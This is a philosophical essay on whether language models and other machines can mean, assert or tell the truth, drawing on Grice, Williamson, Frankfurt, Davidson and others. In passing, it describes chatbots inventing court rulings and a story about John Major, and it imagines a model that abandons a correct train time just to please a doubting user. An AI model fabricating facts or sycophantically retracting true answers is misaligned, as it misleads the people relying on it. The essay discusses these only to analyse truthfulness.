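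In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever apply this view to AI. They imagine a woman called Lucie whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, scored her 550. She wants to know what *makes* that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. She can watch her data pass through it until 550 comes out, but this doesn't answer her question. With different training data, the same underlying program could have learned to assess political affiliation instead.

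Step 2 implies that the meaning of 550 could only be found in the process, but Lucie has looked there and not found it. Cappelen and Dever look to the network's causal history instead. The designers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, until its scores came close to the assessors'. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to humans, so they try to remove the parts that apply only to humans and keep the role of history.

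The defender might object that this gives Lucie's score only borrowed meaning. Haugeland draws a similar contrast between *original* and derivative intentionality. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something, whether or not anyone intends anything. Smoke signals and written words have the derivative kind, because people give them their meaning. The defender could add that the person who can't recognise gold at least intends to use the word as other people do, while SmartCredit intends nothing.

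This may be true, but an output can be false even if its meaning is borrowed. A guidebook that puts the Eiffel Tower in Lyon is wrong, even though it doesn't understand its sentences. If Lucie has always paid her debts and will repay the mortgage, the output 550 misrepresents her, whether or not SmartCredit understands anything about credit. So the claim that machines only borrow their meanings doesn't support step 3.

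### Meanings from training

A network's internal states may also have meanings that nobody gave them. Dretske and Millikan held that a state can represent something because of the function it has acquired, and training might give functions to states inside a network. Suppose one of SmartCredit's units becomes active when an applicant has paid bills late, and training strengthened its connections because this improved the scores. On this account, the unit represents late payment even if nobody at the bank interprets it or knows about it. If it becomes active for an applicant who always paid on time, it misrepresents that applicant.

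Lucie points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose first output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. On a functional account, the bank could be wrong. An engineer could check which facts about applicants the number varies with, and whether training preserved the unit because of that variation. Cappelen and Dever turn to a functional account of this kind to explain predication, the act of applying a description to a particular thing.

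It can be hard to say what job a state has acquired through training. SmartCredit learned to match human assessors, not to predict who would repay. Suppose the assessors gave low scores to everyone from a certain district, and SmartCredit does the same to 100 applicants from there, 90 of whom would have repaid their loans. Its scores are accurate if their job is to indicate what an assessor would say, but 90 of them are wrong if their job is to indicate who will repay.

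The same problem arises for a language model, because training to predict text may give an internal state the function of indicating what people write about Australia's capital, rather than which city is the capital. The two differ when most writers are mistaken. A reliable answer key penalises repeating their mistake, so a state that survives training against one is more plausibly about the city. The answer key is itself text, but most schoolchildren outside Australia also learn about its capital from text.

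### Does meaning require perception?

Schoolchildren have also seen and touched many things, unlike a model trained only on text. In *La notion de vérité à l'épreuve de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Dario Compagno of Paris Nanterre University argues that a machine's statements are neither true nor false in the way human statements are, and he stresses that machines cannot anchor themselves in reality through perception.

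A machine's sentences can probably be true or false even if its symbols are not connected to anything outside it. If a language model and an encyclopaedia give the same melting point for lead, a reader who trusts either will be right or wrong about the same thing. It is more plausible that a machine's statements differ from a person's in what supports them. Someone who writes that her street is flooded has usually looked out of the window, while a model that produces the same sentence may have no such connection to the street.

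But people also make many statements about things they haven't perceived, such as the Battle of Waterloo or the number seven. Someone sympathetic to Compagno could reply that these statements depend on a language in which perception connects other words to things, as seeing a horse helps the dictionary learner understand the word for a foal. In that case, the language as a whole must be connected to perception, but each statement need not be. People who could perceive things wrote a model's training texts, so the question is again whether a machine can borrow its meanings from others.

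Compagno himself has suggested that some criticisms of machine-generated text apply to our own concepts. His seminar talk *Peut l'intelligence artificielle faire évoluer nos notions de vérité et langage* (2023) called AI the clearest proof that one can draw without seeing and write without knowing how to read. In *The myth of meaning*, Paolucci (2025) goes further, arguing that generative AI exposes the limits of theories of meaning that treat human beings as the model. He points out that people also rely on external aids to think. On his view, a machine's lack of human perception need not make its words defective.

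Huneman (2024) proposes that language models refer to sets of possible worlds close to ours (a possible world is a complete way things could have been) and can't distinguish what is very possible from what is actual. The invented rulings in *Mata v. Avianca* fit this description well, since a court could easily have issued rulings like them. The proposal is less convincing for facts that leave many traces in the training texts. If Australia's capital were Melbourne, people would have written different texts, and a model trained on them would give a different answer when asked for the capital. The model's answer therefore depends on which of these worlds is actual.

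### Cameras, search tools and robots

One response to the Chinese Room, known as the *robot reply*, is to try to give the system perception by adding cameras and microphones. According to Müller, Searle answers that these supply "just more Chinese". The man in the room would receive extra symbols without knowing that they came from a camera.

But the camera is connected to the street despite the man's ignorance. Step 2 is about whether a program's symbols are connected to anything outside the program, and a robot's symbols could be connected to hamburgers even if nothing in the robot understood what a hamburger was.

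Sensors alone don't show that a machine has meanings of its own. In the early 1970s, Shakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, could perceive its surroundings, build a model of them, interpret sentences in terms of that model, and carry out plans. But as Nunes and Antunes point out, human programmers had worked out how its symbols related to one another and to the world. By contrast, nobody has to specify these relations one by one for networks that learn from examples.

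Images, search tools and physical action could each strengthen a network's connections to the world. A network that learns from captioned photographs can link the word "horse" to how horses look. This may rule out interpretations that fit the text but not the photographs, as the turnstile ruled out seven readings of the adder.

A search tool can make a model's outputs depend on recent events. The model whose training ended in March could look up the June election, and its answer would depend on who won. It could also check a court's records to see whether a ruling exists, which would help with Huneman's distinction between the possible and the actual. But a search often returns only what other people have written, so the connection may still be second-hand.

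Action provides a more direct test of whether a program's symbols are connected to the world. Suppose a robot's program records a cup as being on the left side of a table when it is on the right. The robot reaches to the left and finds nothing. It can then correct its record without anyone interpreting its symbols. If the robot keeps finding cups when nobody is watching, it is hard to see how the link between its symbols and the cups could depend on our interpretation.

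Haugeland includes this kind of interaction among the tests of a good interpretation. If we read a symbol as a decision to do something, the robot should generally then do it. If a machine produces a symbol whenever a rabbit runs past, we should not read that symbol as a report of a flaming giraffe.

Müller's problem about multiple causes still arises, because the robot's symbol depends on the cup, on the light it reflects and on the camera's signal. To succeed, though, the robot must reach somewhere else when someone moves the cup, but not when only the light and the camera's signal change. This is a reason to take the symbol to be about the cup's position, and it doesn't depend on anyone's desire to refer.

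Action may not ground every word. Alberts (2020), in *Not cheating on the Turing Test*, distinguishes a stronger and a weaker reading of the grounding problem, and argues that trying to satisfy the stronger one in AI is problematic in both theory and practice. Alberts looks to robots to ground as much language as possible in the weaker sense. Some words may depend on having a particular kind of body. Nunes and Antunes think having a digestive system helps people ground part of their vocabulary, and robots don't have one.

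Even a robot whose symbols are connected to the world might not mean anything *by* its words. Haugeland thought that one reason we don't think a book is speaking to us is that it pays no attention to what is written in it. He thought that if a robot acted on its opinions, defended them, and changed them when it met contrary evidence, this would suggest that they really were its own. But he also thought that machines built as formal systems would probably never behave with the full range of human common sense and values.

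### Which readings of step 2 survive?

The table applies four readings of step 2 to three machines. The adder works properly and people use it for sums, and the robot learns from the results of its actions.

| Reading of step 2 | Adder | Language model trained on text | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside affects the outputs | False | False | False |
| Once we fix the machine and its input, nothing else outside affects the outputs | True | True, apart from any random draw | True, apart from any random draw |
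| Nothing outside gives the outputs meaning | False | False, if borrowed meaning counts | False, if borrowed meaning counts |
| The outputs have only borrowed meaning | True | Disputed | Disputed, and harder to defend |

It still holds that once a computer and its input are fixed, the rest of the world makes no further difference to its output, but this doesn't distinguish computers from people. The same would presumably be true of what a person said if we could fix everything about her body and everything that reaches her senses.

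The claim that outputs have only borrowed meaning is true of the adder and may be true of every computer. But it wouldn't support step 3 either way, because a machine can make mistakes even where its symbols have no outside meaning. Haugeland points out that a chess program can follow its rules of thumb perfectly and still make many mistakes in the game, because the rules are clumsy. Chess is as self-contained as peg solitaire, so a program that needlessly loses its queen has made a mistake even if the queen stands for nothing. The defender can say that only people care about winning, but that objection concerns the machine's aims, not what its symbols are connected to.

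Borrowed meaning matters more for steps 4 and 5. The man in the Chinese Room may send out a true answer about the hamburger, but he isn't telling anyone the truth about it, because he doesn't know the story is about a hamburger.

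## Does telling the truth require an intention?

A station clock correctly shows ten to nine, and a witness in court correctly says that a robbery happened at ten to nine. Only the witness seems to have told the truth. If the clock had stopped days ago and the witness had made up the time, so that both were right by luck, we would call the clock broken but the witness dishonest. According to step 4 of the argument, the difference is that telling the truth takes an intention, which a witness has and a clock lacks.

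We can test the explanation on the sentence "The train leaves at 9:14", given in answer to a passenger's question. A station clerk might say it after reading the timetable. A departure board might display it because the railway's database sent that entry. A language model might write it on the passenger's phone, either after looking up a timetable or without access to one. Suppose the timetable does give 9:14 and the sentence is about the timetable, so a later breakdown doesn't make it false.

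### Meaning to inform someone

Grice, who contrasted measles spots with the bell on a bus, explained what a speaker means by what she intends. He did not set out to define assertion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* turns his account into a definition. A speaker asserts something to a hearer if she intends three things:

1. that her utterance will make the hearer believe it;
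2. that the hearer will recognise this intention;
3. that the hearer will believe it at least partly because she has this intention.

The third condition captures Grice's distinction between telling people something and letting them know it. If the clerk turns her screen round, the passenger can read the time for herself, but if the clerk says "9:14", the passenger has to rely on the clerk's word.

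A clerk who says "9:40" to make the passenger miss her train also meets all three conditions. So Grice's account explains what it is to tell somebody *something*. To be truthful, the clerk must also believe what she says.

The conditions may be too strict even for people. A witness under hostile questioning may have no hope of convincing anyone, and so not intend to, but she still asserts her answer when she repeats it. Searle concluded that a speaker need only intend her hearer to understand her. Bernard Williams, who divided truthfulness into accuracy and sincerity, required even less. He thought that a sincere assertion just expresses a belief, and that only an insincere speaker needs to intend the hearer to think she believes what she says. A clerk who answers the same question for the hundredth time while counting change fits Williams's description better than Grice's.

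If Williams is right, step 4 names the wrong requirement. A person can tell the truth without intending to affect what her hearer thinks, as long as she speaks because of what she believes. The philosopher Peter Pagin similarly holds that people make informative utterances partly *because they are true*, but he has to explain this phrase in terms of the speaker's belief. The departure board displays 9:14 because the timetable gives 9:14, so if a purely causal link to the truth were enough, every working departure board would be truthful.

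### Rules for asserting

Another explanation of what the witness adds is that she is subject to a rule. The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that a single rule of the form "assert *p* only if *p* has property C" governs assertion. Philosophers disagree about what C is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main candidates are that *p* is true, that the speaker believes it, that she has good reason to believe it, and that she knows it.

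The candidates have the same implications for most ordinary assertions, so philosophers compare them using unusual ones. In a standard example, someone reads a café clock that has been stuck at 4.35 for days and says, correctly, that it is 4.35. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence favours evolution. The table presents versions of such cases in which four clerks all say "The train leaves at 9:14".

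| What the clerk has to go on | Truth rule | Belief rule | Good-reason rule | Knowledge rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current timetable | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Last year's timetable, by an innocent mix-up; the time is the same | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| A timetable that the railway changed to 9:20 a minute ago | Broken | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| The current timetable, which he irrationally disbelieves but passes on | Kept | Broken | Kept | Broken |

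Few passengers would blame any of these clerks, which favours the good-reason rule. Defenders of the knowledge rule reply that the clerks with the old timetables broke the rule but have an excuse. The clerk who disbelieves the timetable gives a true and useful answer, but he isn't truthful, because he doesn't believe it.

None of the four rules mentions an intention, and the departure board conforms to the truth rule whenever it is right. But on Williamson's view, an utterance is an assertion because the rule applies to it, whether or not the speaker follows the rule. A lie, for example, is an assertion that breaks it. Conforming to a rule doesn't show that the rule applies. A tree never breaks the speed limit, but it isn't subject to one. Likewise, the board's record of true sentences doesn't show that it is subject to a rule about asserting them.

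A language model may be most like the clerk who passes on a well-supported sentence without believing it. But the clerk can believe timetables, and he knows that he doubts this one. It is less clear that a model can believe or doubt anything.

### Evidence and judgement

The linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024) argue in *The Human and the Mechanical* that a computer cannot tell the truth. They start from the rule that a speaker may assert a sentence only if she is committed to its truth. This commitment comes from what they call a *veridicality judgement*, a judgement about whether something is the case.

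Our choice of words shows how strong a judgement is. "The train leaves at 9:14" expresses full commitment, "It must leave at 9:14" partial commitment, and "It might leave at 9:14" only that the speaker doesn't rule it out. A clerk with the timetable in front of her will say "leaves", while a new clerk who knows only that trains usually go at fourteen minutes past the hour will say "must leave". Similarly, someone watching the rain through a window doesn't say "It must be raining", because she can see that it is.

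The judgement draws on two sources. *Exogenous* evidence comes from outside the speaker and concerns the world. *Endogenous* evidence consists of her own beliefs, preferences and expectations. In a formula that Giannakidou and Mari take from their work with a colleague, the likelihood a speaker assigns to *p* is

μ(*p* | C ∩ B)

where C is the outside content and B is her set of beliefs and preferences. They conclude that ChatGPT cannot form such a judgement. It can produce "leaves", "must leave" or "might leave", but on their view it only mimics the judgements these words normally express. It follows from their rule that ChatGPT is in no position to assert anything. They add that it cannot lie, because a liar has to judge what is true before deciding to say something else. It can mislead people, but not on purpose.

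The argument is weaker for train times than for opinions. Giannakidou and Mari first say that machines lack both sources, but they later grant that ChatGPT "certainly has content C", because it works from text. They also say that preferences matter for judgements like "The duck is delicious" but not for plain statements of fact. Someone who hates Russian writers and wishes that Ariadne hadn't read *War and Peace* can still truthfully report that she has. A train time is also a plain fact, so a lack of preferences shouldn't prevent anyone from stating it truthfully.

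They could reply that even the clerk needs background beliefs, because she has to decide which sources to trust. That is true, but a program can also rank the railway's own timetable above an old forum post. They would need a separate argument to show that this ranking isn't trusting one source more than another.

Their argument therefore depends mostly on their other claim, that ChatGPT has no notion of truth because nothing connects it to the world. They say the only notion it could have is that the truth is whatever occurs most often in its data. This is a reasonable worry about a model with no timetable, which would probably keep writing 9:14 after the railway changed the time. But the clerk reads the time off a screen, and if that connects her sentence to the train, looking up the same timetable should connect the model's sentence to it in a similar way.

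The rule about commitment also doesn't show that a model can't assert. A liar isn't committed to what she says, yet Giannakidou and Mari count lies as "non-cooperative assertions". So on their account, a speaker without the commitment can assert something but shouldn't. To show that ChatGPT can't assert anything at all, they need the stronger claim that it can't take anything to be true, even when it has looked up the answer.

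### Talking without regard for the truth

Some critics accept that a model cannot lie but think that it does bullshit, in the technical sense that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word in the 1980s. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true, whereas liars pay attention to the truth because they want to lead people away from it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who declares that the people of a town make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

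Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. In their Scientific American article, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they object to calling a model's falsehoods "hallucinations". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his eyesight, which usually shows him what is there, has gone wrong. A chatbot that invents a court case is working as usual, because it produces its true sentences in the same way. They conclude that it is bullshitting "even when it says true things". On this view, a model that correctly writes "9:14" without a timetable is bullshitting.

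The Glasgow philosophers call bullshit *hard* when it is meant to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and *soft* when it is not. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it has intentions, they think its design suggests that it aims to sound convincing. They are less sure that it produces hard bullshit, which would require something like an intention to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation.

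Neither half of the argument for soft bullshit is secure. A design can have more than one aim, and developers who train a model against an answer key reward it for being right as well as for sounding right. Nor can the lack of an intention to convey truths be enough to make something a bullshitter, because a stone lacks that intention too. Rehak denies that a machine can talk even careless nonsense, because it has no motives. Similarly, Fisher objects that wind in the trees that sounds like "shhh" isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to form the word "hi" aren't greeting anyone. If a model has no intentions, perhaps it doesn't say anything, and then it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

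Fisher solves this by describing the process without mentioning attitudes. She defines *mindless bullshitting* as putting out a statement in response to a request for facts "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". A model does this whenever it only predicts the next words, without retrieving its answer from a source or checking the answer against one before releasing it. The source needn't be good, just as a person who relies on a bad newspaper may be wrong without being a bullshitter.

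Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe how John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. In October 2023 it described a garden party in the summer of 1992 where Major misstepped, fell in and smiled good-naturedly. In November it replied that there was no record of the incident. It seemed to her that the system had begun to check its answers, but she adds that other users could still get invented stories from it. We can learn little from two replies, because the system chooses its words partly at random.

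Rehak could accept Fisher's definition because it doesn't accuse the machine of carelessness, though he might still object to the name. The definition usefully separates the model that looks up the 9:14 from the model that doesn't. But a system that avoids bullshit in Fisher's sense may still not be truthful. Fisher imagines one that checks all its sentences and releases only those it finds false. A truthful system would have to release a sentence because it had passed the check. That begins to sound like saying something because one takes it to be true, if passing a check can count as taking something to be true.

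### Beliefs and intentions that a machine could have

Functionalists, the target of Kripke's argument about machines, think a computer could have a belief, at least in principle, if one of its states plays the part of a belief in the system. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes this approach and asks whether language models have internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. It surveys several philosophical theories of representation and argues, from research on the insides of models, that the models meet their conditions. *AI Deception* (2023) notes that many functionalists take it as evidence of real beliefs and goals when attributing them to a system explains its behaviour well, but that others require more.

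The system's capabilities matter. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) points out that a simple chatbot cannot look inside a pot and report whether it is full of water. The paper urges caution about saying that such a program believes things, but holds that the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add capabilities.

Suppose a model on the passenger's phone looks up the time of her train and finds that it leaves at 9:14. The model advises her to leave home at 8:40, warns her that a call at nine will overlap with the journey, and revises both pieces of advice when the railway moves the train to 9:20. Its record of the time then plays much the same role as the clerk's belief. Another model answers "9:14", then "9:40" when she repeats the question, and gives advice that fits neither time. It is hard to say that this model believes anything about the train, even though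 its first answer was true.

We can look for an intention to inform in the same way. If the passenger misunderstands and replies "Great, 9:40 then", a system that intends her to know the time should correct her. If that fails, it should try other words, and if she already knows the time, it needn't mention it. A system that reliably did all this would have something close to the first of Grice's three intentions. The other two would require more, since they concern what the passenger recognises about the system.

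Cappelen and Dever go much further in a more recent book. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires behind its words. The paper reasonably objects that they don't explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, if it has any. A system that corrects the passenger's mistake gives us some idea of what one such intention could be, but it is a fairly simple one.

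*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot perform speech acts such as asserting, because they don't understand other minds. On its view, understanding other minds means having a causal theory of them, and language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. The step from not understanding other minds to not asserting is natural on Grice's account, which requires the speaker to have intentions about what her hearer will think. It is much less natural on Williams's, since the clerk who answers while counting change may not be thinking about the passenger's mind at all. The claim about causal relations is also easier to defend for a model that has only read text than for a system that acts and learns from the results.

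### Being answerable for a sentence

So far, the difference between the witness and the clock has depended on what is inside the witness. Commitment accounts focus instead on what happens after she speaks. They hold that to assert something is to become answerable for its truth. *Making AI Intelligible* quotes a version by the philosopher John MacFarlane, in which a speaker who asserts something commits herself to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. Michael Rescorla, another defender of commitment accounts, thinks the only rules about assertion are that a speaker must defend what she asserted or take it back when someone challenges it. He thinks no rules govern when to make an assertion.

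If the passenger returns and complains that there is no 9:14, the clerk must produce the timetable or admit her mistake, even if she never privately meant what she said. A departure board can't respond to the complaint in either way.

A language model can produce the words of a defence or an apology, but the words alone don't show that it is honouring a commitment. Suppose the passenger only asks "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer to 9:40, although the timetable gives 9:14. Someone who is committed to withdrawing false statements doesn't withdraw true ones just to please people. A model that checked again and stood by 9:14 would behave much more like a good clerk.

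Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, think that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Good behaviour when challenged would not be enough. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but they argue that such a model still fails the second, which they derive from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

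The clerk's case makes the requirement plausible. If she keeps giving wrong times, passengers will complain and stop believing her, which gives her a reason to take care. Users can complain about a model too, and its developers may then retrain it. Whether that counts as a sanction depends on whether the model has anything to lose, since a person who stops consulting an unreliable barometer isn't punishing it.

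*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* holds that speech acts always create commitments, and concludes that either chatbots don't speak at all or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to cover them. Butlin and Viebahn allow for an intermediate possibility, in which people use AI systems to make *proxy assertions* on their behalf. The railway could likewise assert the departure time through its board, and the speaker would then be the railway rather than the board.

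Commitment accounts show how somebody could assert something without Grice's intentions, but not how she could be truthful without beliefs. The clerk who lies about the 9:40 takes on the same commitment as an honest clerk, which is why the passenger can hold the lie against her.

### Who tells the passenger the truth?

The table compares the clerk, the board and the two kinds of model. The sentence is true in every case, and the clerk believes it. Some verdicts apply a view to cases that its defenders did not discuss.

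| What truth-telling takes, besides a true sentence | Clerk | Departure board | Model without a timetable | Model that looks it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grice's intentions, and a belief | Yes | No | Very doubtful | Only if it can intend to be recognised as informing someone |
| A belief that leads to the utterance (Williams) | Yes | No | Only if training gave it a belief about this train | Only if the record it uses is a belief |
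| A judgement based on evidence about the world (Giannakidou and Mari) | Yes | No | No | No, though their reasons are weaker here |
| Exposure to sanctions (Butlin and Viebahn), and a belief | Yes | No, though the railway may speak through it | No | No |
| States that do the work of belief and intention | Yes | No | Probably not | Possibly |

The clerk who irrationally disbelieves the timetable is a person with plenty of intentions but would still fail every row, so having intentions in general isn't enough. The two models can also get different results even if they have the same weights, because one has access to a timetable and acts on what it finds. A general claim that language models can or cannot tell the truth doesn't account for this difference.

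### Widening the idea of assertion

One could object that all these views were made to fit people, so it is no surprise that people fit them best. *Making AI Intelligible* sorts theories of assertion into four groups, which define it by its norms, effects, causes or commitments. Cappelen and Dever predict that current theories will prove too centred on humans. They suggest removing the features that only humans have, as they did with theories of meaning, until the remaining notion of assertion can fit machines.

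Cappelen and Dever don't carry out this project themselves, partly because they each have doubts about it. Cappelen is sceptical that assertion is a useful category at all. Dever is sympathetic to the view that anyone who applies a description to a thing has already committed herself, which would leave a theory of assertion with nothing to explain. But they suggest that we should expect assertion to be whatever kind of act gives its audience the most knowledge, so they find the knowledge rule tempting.

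By that standard, the departure board does well, since it probably informs more passengers in a morning than the clerk does. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which a human employee or a computer makes the same announcement over the same airport loudspeaker. If the employee's announcement is an assertion, it is fair to ask why the computer's isn't. A supporter of language models might grant that they cannot believe, decide or intend, and call their outputs *quasi-assertions*. The speaker's attitudes may make no difference to how hearers get knowledge from an announcement. A passenger who hears "The train leaves at 9:14" can learn the departure time without knowing whether the voice was live.

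*Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds strong reasons both for and against the thesis that chatbots can assert, and asks how to account for both. A promising answer is that the two sides are often talking about different things. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes about whether models take part in language conflate distinct dimensions of meaning and agency. These distinctions are easy to miss in the clerk's case because she gives the passenger information, believes it and is accountable for it all at once. The board gives the information without believing it. The model that looks up the time gives the information and may have something like a belief, but it is doubtful whether it can be accountable for anything.

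If "assertion" covers anything that passes on knowledge in words, the board and the model that looks up the time both assert the truth about the train. This wider sense is useful for many purposes, but it doesn't refute steps 4 and 5, which concern truthfulness in the narrower sense. The difference affects what a suspicious passenger should ask. The only questions she needs to ask about the board are whether it is working and whether its data are up to date, but she can also ask whether the clerk believes what he says and whether he wants her to catch the train.

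## Does telling the truth require an understanding of fiction?

An actor playing a station clerk says on stage, "The train leaves at 9:14". Even if a real train happens to leave then, he hasn't told the audience about it. A real clerk who says the same words to a passenger has told the passenger something. According to step 4 of the argument, telling the truth requires both an intention and a grasp of the difference between fact and fiction, so the real clerk tells the truth partly because she knows she isn't acting.

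More exactly, the claim is that nobody can put a sentence forward as true without knowing that she could instead have put it forward as a lie, a guess or part of a story. She needn't have told stories herself or be right about which stories are true. Lorusso's *The force of false and the weakness of truth* quotes the Italian semiotician and novelist Umberto Eco on this point. Schools in classical Greece taught as history that Ulysses killed the men who had taken over his house, and we call it a legend. A Greek who believed the story could still tell the truth about other things.

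Arguments by Eco, Donald Davidson and Ludwig Wittgenstein seem to support the claim. They are easy to confuse because all three involve the idea that truth needs a contrast. But Eco contrasts truth with lying, Davidson contrasts it with error, and Wittgenstein was interested in what a child has to learn.

### Eco on what people can use to lie

In *A Theory of Semiotics*, Eco defines a sign as anything that can stand for something else, whether or not the other thing exists. He concludes that semiotics, the study of signs, covers everything that people can use to lie. He adds that if we can't use a thing to tell a lie, we can't use it to tell the truth, or "to tell" anything at all.

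This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it applies to the things people use rather than to the people themselves. Smoke can't lie, but someone can use it to deceive burglars by lighting a fire in an empty cottage so that they think she is at home. A shopkeeper can cheat a customer by pointing to the display of an adder he knows to be faulty. The display therefore passes Eco's test, and an honest shopkeeper can use a working one to tell the truth. Eco also accepts that a signal no human sent can signify something to a person, provided that it follows rules she knows. He thinks a signal carries information without signifying anything only when it passes from one machine to another. This doesn't settle whether the adder itself can tell anybody anything.

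Eco (1986), in *Semiotics and the Philosophy of Language*, applies the idea to formal systems. He argues that nobody can lie *with* arithmetic if we treat it purely as a system of related elements. Someone who says that 2 + 2 = 5 is simply wrong, because she has broken the system's laws. A teacher who deliberately teaches children false sums is lying *about* arithmetic, in ordinary language. Lying also becomes possible when numerals name quantities of things, as when someone says there are three apples on a table that has four.

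The example is a problem for anyone who accepts both halves of the argument about computers. Eco agrees that a purely formal system leaves no room for lying, which is consistent with step 5. But he assumes that there is a right and a wrong in such a system, so being formal can't be what rules out error. Anyone defending step 3 has to add that only a person can be in the wrong.

To get a condition on speakers, we have to replace "can be used to lie" with "can lie". Bernard Williams took roughly this step. According to *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023), he thought that people can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to assert it insincerely, and that a machine lacks the will to make such a choice. The condition is plausible if it means that speakers must control what they say. If a drug made someone blurt out her beliefs, we might say that she had revealed the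 truth rather than told it. The condition is less plausible if it means that speakers must be able to bring themselves to lie, since some people are probably too honest for that. Either way, the alternative Williams has in mind is lying, and his condition doesn't mention fiction.

### Davidson on belief and error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1975) holds in "Thought and Talk" that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, which requires a grasp of the contrast between truth and error. He also holds that we get this contrast only by interpreting what other people say. In his example, a dog chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. Davidson resists saying that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree, though this is a natural way to describe it.

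In a later essay, "Rational Animals", Davidson supported the first claim with an example about surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. He thinks your surprise involves noticing a difference between what you believed and what is the case. However, surprise may need much less than that. A dog that runs to its bowl and finds it empty may sniff around and look again because the world didn't match its expectation. It needn't have a thought about that expectation.

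If Davidson is right that believing requires a grasp of truth and error, a truthful speaker must have that grasp, because she says what she believes. Several philosophers dispute his account of belief. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) separates two of his premises, that a believer must have the concept of belief and that having this concept requires interpreting other people's utterances, and argues that his defence of both is too compressed to be convincing. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock is also unconvinced by the argument from the concept of belief, and holds that nothing Davidson says rules out simple thoughts in animals.

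The most obvious objection to Davidson's condition is that it excludes animals and infants. David Hume would have found this absurd. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, he thought no truth was more evident than that animals think and reason, as people do. Davidson could accept that a dog behaves intelligently and still deny that it has beliefs in the full sense. He gets some support from Wittgenstein, who remarked that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it *tomorrow*. *Donald Davidson*, a university page on "Rational Animals", suggests reading that essay as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark. But the remark shows at most that some thoughts need language, not that all do.

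How Davidson's argument applies to infants depends largely on what it means to have "the concept of belief". Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, considers three readings: a demanding one from developmental psychology, a weaker one that requires only a conception of objective reality, and one in between. Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument fails on all three. The demanding reading requires a child to understand that beliefs can be false. In the best-known test of this, by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner (1983), a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate away, and his mother moves it while he is out. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look. Children usually start to answer correctly at about four, while younger ones tend to point to where the chocolate really is. If only children who pass have beliefs, then a three-year-old who fails the test doesn't believe that the cat is in the garden,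 even when she tells her father it is.

Other experiments suggest that infants grasp something about false beliefs much earlier. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a woman hiding a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where the toy really was, as if they had expected her to make a mistake. Psychologists dispute whether longer looks are evidence that infants have a concept of false belief. If they are, infants have this concept before they can interpret much of what anyone says, and Davidson's second premise is doubtful.

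Davidson's main objection in the dog's case is that it has no language, but a language model produces mostly language. To deny that a model meets his condition, a follower of Davidson would have to argue that it can produce the words "true" and "mistaken" without grasping the contrast between them. That argument would apply even to a model that had never encountered a novel, because the contrast is between being right and being wrong.

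### Wittgenstein on learning to lie

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that lying is a language-game that we have to learn like any other. By a language-game he means a use of words that belongs to some activity, such as giving orders or guessing riddles. He also asks why a dog can't simulate pain, and whether it is too honest. He later answers that a dog "cannot be a hypocrite, but neither can he be sincere". Neither a baby's cry nor a dog's whimper is honest or dishonest, because neither creature has learned to lie or pretend.

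Of the three arguments, this one is closest to step 4, because it makes sincerity depend on something the speaker could do instead. But it doesn't establish how much the speaker must have learned. A child who says "Cat gone" when the cat has left the room differs from the dog even if she has never told a lie. She can say it at the wrong time, her parents can correct her, and she can correct them.

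In "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975), John Searle argued that Wittgenstein was wrong to think lying has to be learned separately. On Searle's view, a liar breaks a rule for making statements, and anyone who has learned a rule already knows what it would be to break it. Telling stories is different because it has its own conventions, and a person who hadn't learned them would take a novelist for a liar. If Searle is right, learning to state facts brings an understanding of lying, but not of fiction.

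### How a story differs from a lie

Some philosophers have considered storytellers liars. Hume, for example, described poets as liars by profession. The Elizabethan writer Philip Sidney had already given the reply that most philosophers now prefer: the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lieth".

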